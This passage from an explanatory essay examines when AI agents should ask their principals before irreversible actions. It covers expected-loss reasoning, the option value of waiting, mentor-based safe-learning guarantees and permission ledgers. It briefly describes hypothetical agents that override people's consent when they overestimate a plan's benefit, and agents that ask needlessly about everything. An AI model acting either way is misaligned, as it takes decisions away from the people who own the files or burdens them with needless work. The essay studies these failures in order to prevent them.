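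So in practice the agent should always ask before an action that could do this much harm. That works if such actions are rare, but almost any action could lead to disaster through some imaginable chain of events, and an agent that took every such possibility seriously would ask about everything. If the agent thinks that renaming a log file has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss of ten billion minutes, the expected loss is ten minutes, so it should ask. If it puts the chance at one in a trillion, the expected loss is under a second, so it should act. The agent has no evidence for either number, yet its choice depends on which one it uses.

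Many of these questions would be useless even if the danger were real, because a question prevents a loss only if the principal can recognise it. A principal who knows nothing about the imagined disaster will approve the renaming.

### The option value of waiting

Before an irreversible step, an agent can sometimes learn more just by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a way to value this chance to learn. Economists apply it to choices such as whether to develop a piece of land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple two-period version.

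Suppose deleting the logs frees disk space worth ten minutes a month, and the agent is planning for two months. At the end of the first month, a court will announce whether it wants the logs. There is a 10% chance that the court will want them, and if it does and the agent has already deleted them, the company loses 150 minutes.

| Plan | First month | Second month, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
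| Delete now | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Keep the logs whatever the court decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then delete only if the court doesn't want them | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that compares only deleting now with keeping the logs for good will delete them. Waiting is better, because it keeps both choices open until the agent knows more. In Fisher's notation, the option value is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

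Here θ is the court's decision, B(0, θ) is the second-month benefit of having kept the logs, and B(1, θ) is the second-month benefit of having deleted them. The option value in the example is 9 − 0 = 9 minutes. It is never negative, for the same reason that free information does no harm on average, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead measures the gain over the best immediate commitment, which here is 9 − 5 = 4 minutes.

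Asking can be even better. If the company's lawyer already knows what the court will decide and can answer in one minute, the agent expects to save 17 minutes by asking today.

Waiting helps only if the agent will learn something. If the court's decision were never going to arrive, deleting now would be the best plan. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that nobody can recover but allows further warming. Similarly, a full disk may stop a machine from recording new logs, and nobody can recover the entries it missed.

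Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. An hour spent restoring files from a backup can't be recovered, but the loss is small. An agent can also carry out only part of an irreversible action, such as deleting half the logs. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when partial steps are possible.

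The calculation still requires a prior probability. In the example, waiting is better than deleting now only if the chance that the court wants the logs is above about 7%.

### Learning from a mentor

Some researchers have designed agents that decide when to ask without estimating the loss from each mistake. These agents can hand any decision to a *mentor*, usually a person, and learn from what the mentor does.

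Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces a new situation in each of T rounds and can ask a mentor for help. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of these probabilities, so small risks build up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its *regret*, R, is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus its own.

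Plaut and colleagues first proved that the problem has no general solution. If the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the situations into so many separate regions that the agent can ask about only a few of them. It has to guess in the rest, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

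The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call the second condition *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's actions and checks some predictions by asking at random, much like the audit questions described earlier. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from every one in which it has seen the mentor choose the predicted action. Random checks keep its mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. If n numbers describe each situation and the other quantities are fixed, then

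expected regret = O(T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T)

so the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks towards zero as T grows.

An agent that has seen the principal delete March's debugging logs can delete April's, but it should ask before deleting a folder of payment records. This works only if the agent's similarity measure treats debugging logs and payment records as very different.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change what happens next and that also have to do their job well. Its example of the difficulty is a choice between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other to Hell, where they are low forever. An agent that has tried neither action cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one try.

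Many earlier performance measures ask only whether the agent does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing fine, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They proved that

regret = O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) log T)

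This total grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier guarantee for a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward. The mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The agent takes an action only if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act. The agent's average regret per step is at most a constant times H^(−1/4), where H is the number of steps over which rewards matter.

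This agent can end up performing better than its mentor, as long as the mentor occasionally chooses the best action. The agent starts by giving all its hypotheses equal probability. These probabilities don't have to be right for the guarantee to hold, but one of the hypotheses has to be true.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a far larger list of possible worlds, which can include every world that a computer could simulate. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, enough to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It is likely to hand over to the mentor if it thinks the mentor might do much better than this worst case, and it always does so if every plan would earn nothing in its worst case.

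Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also proved a safety result for any event E that has never happened, provided that the agent's models are rich enough to represent it:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

To see why, imagine a model that matches the real world except that all rewards stop once E happens. Until E happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so the agent avoids E. The number w is the weight the agent gave this model at the start. Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

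The protection covers only new events. Once the mentor has permanently deleted an audit record, doing so again is no longer unprecedented.

| Agent | How often it asks | What it assumes about the mentor | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times in T rounds | Follows a fixed, learnable policy and is almost always safe | Measure of similarity |
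| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in T steps | Follows a fixed, learnable policy, which need not be the best | Measure of similarity |
| Kosoy | About H^(1/4) times | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | List of hypotheses |
| Cohen and Hutter | With a probability that falls to zero, at no stated rate | Follows some policy on the agent's list and would not cause the catastrophe | List of world-models |

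The risk bound that Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 is far above one in a million for a realistic number of tasks. With n = 1 and constants and logarithms left out, it allows an extra 1% risk of catastrophe over a million rounds, and it would take 10^18 rounds to fall to one in a million. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee can bring the risk below one in a million for any number of tasks if the designer sets β close enough to 100%. If w is one in a million, β must exceed 99.9999999999%. The designer can choose such a value, but a more pessimistic agent may need the mentor for much longer. Both guarantees give upper limits on the risk, so real agents might do far better.

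The agents may also ask very often. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the 2025 bound allows questions on 3% of steps if one number describes each situation, 53% if ten do, and 93% if a hundred do. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly. Kosoy's agent asks far less often, but the constant in its bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's agent can run only with very simple sets of models.

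Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous plan, even one they would never have chosen themselves. Before an irreversible step, it may therefore be safer for an agent to ask the mentor what they would do than to ask them to approve its plan.

### Fixed rules or calculation

A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule, such as "always confirm before deleting". Suppose that in 1,000 tasks an agent deletes 985 files that are easy to restore, deletes ten that nobody can restore, and overwrites five that nobody can restore. It is wrong about 1% of the restorable files, and each mistake wastes ten minutes. For each of the other 15, it has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and a mistake loses a million minutes. A question takes one minute, and the principal catches every mistake the agent asks about.

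| How the agent decides | Questions | Expected loss in minutes, including questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates with the right probabilities | 15 | 114 |
| Calculates, but puts the chance of an irreversible mistake at one in 100 million | 0 | 1,599 |
| Confirms before every deletion | 995 | 1,495 |
| Confirms before every irreversible deletion | 10 | 609 |
| Confirms before every irreversible change | 15 | 114 |

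The overconfident agent never asks. A fixed rule to confirm every deletion makes an agent ask however confident it is, but the result is nearly as bad, because most of the questions are needless and the rule doesn't cover overwriting. If 995 requests tire the principal so much that they catch only 5% of the mistakes, the expected loss rises by more than 1,000 minutes. *Proactive Service Agents* also counts repeated confirmation as a burden that changes the best policy, and notes that fixed thresholds transfer poorly between users.

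In this example, confirming before every irreversible change works as well as a perfect calculation, without the agent having to estimate probabilities. But the agent has to recognise which changes are irreversible. Changing how long a system keeps its logs may look harmless, but it can delete thousands of files overnight.

*Proactive Service Agents* proposes a limit that lies between a rule and a calculation. The agent may take an action only if

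P(severe loss > H) ≤ ε

where H is the largest acceptable loss and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. If ε is one in 100,000, this limit doesn't stop the agent from renaming a file because of a one-in-a-billion disaster, however large. The agent would also have to leave such remote losses out of its expected utility, or they would make it ask anyway. The limit doesn't protect against overconfidence, because the agent estimates the probability itself.

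A developer can combine the methods by requiring confirmation for a short list of irreversible actions and letting the agent calculate whether to ask about everything else. The agent can then ask about actions that aren't on the list, but it can't skip a required confirmation.

### Permission when the answer is predictable

An agent may also need to ask when it already knows what the answer will be. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient will agree to an operation still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, an agent that is certain a colleague would let it delete their old logs may still need to ask, because the logs belong to the colleague.

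*Proactive Service Agents* keeps the agent's beliefs about what people want separate from a *permission ledger*, a record of what they have authorised. Each entry specifies the object, purpose, permitted action and expiry date. Only a verified event, such as someone giving or withdrawing consent, can change the ledger. If the colleague has accepted the agent's last ten suggestions, the agent can become more confident that they will accept the next one, but the ledger stays the same. The agent chooses the best of the actions that the ledger permits and that meet the limit on severe losses. If it lacks permission to act, the agent may still ask for permission.

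When an agent needs permission to act, a question can be valuable even if the agent is certain of the answer. Suppose that deleting the colleague's logs would save ten minutes, and the agent is certain that the colleague will say yes. Without permission, the best it can do is leave the logs alone, which saves nothing, so the question is worth ten minutes even though its expected information gain is zero. Howard's comparison between deciding after an answer and deciding now still works, but the gain comes from a newly permitted action instead of new knowledge.

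A designer could treat consent as part of utility by adding a penalty for acting without permission. If the penalty is 500 minutes, the agent acts without permission whenever it expects to gain more than that. An agent that overestimates the benefit of its plan would therefore override people in the cases where they most need a say. Raising the penalty makes this rarer, but an infinite penalty would stop an agent that treats permission as a probability from ever acting, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that it lacks permission makes the expected loss infinite.

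Consent therefore works better as a constraint, with permission recorded as a fact instead of estimated. Unlike a calculation of outcomes, the constraint also reflects the right people may have to decide about their own files, even when the agent would decide correctly. *Proactive Service Agents* argues for this structure but doesn't test it in an experiment.

A strict constraint can do harm in an emergency. If a disk is about to fill up while the owner of the files is asleep, an agent without permission has to let the system fail. The owner can reduce this risk by granting conditional permission in advance, such as "move my old logs to the backup machine if the disk is more than 95% full".

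The agent also has to interpret the permission it receives. "Clear out the old log files" authorises some deletion, but it leaves both the goal and the extent of the permission unclear. If the agent deleted only the files covered by every reading of the instruction, it could delete logs from the old server that are more than thirty days old, and would have to ask about the rest. That is sensible for permanent deletion but excessive for moving files to a folder. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore separates permission to read, draft, make reversible changes, communicate with outsiders and make irreversible commitments. The principal could then let the agent move any file it thinks is old, but require a clear yes before it permanently deletes one.
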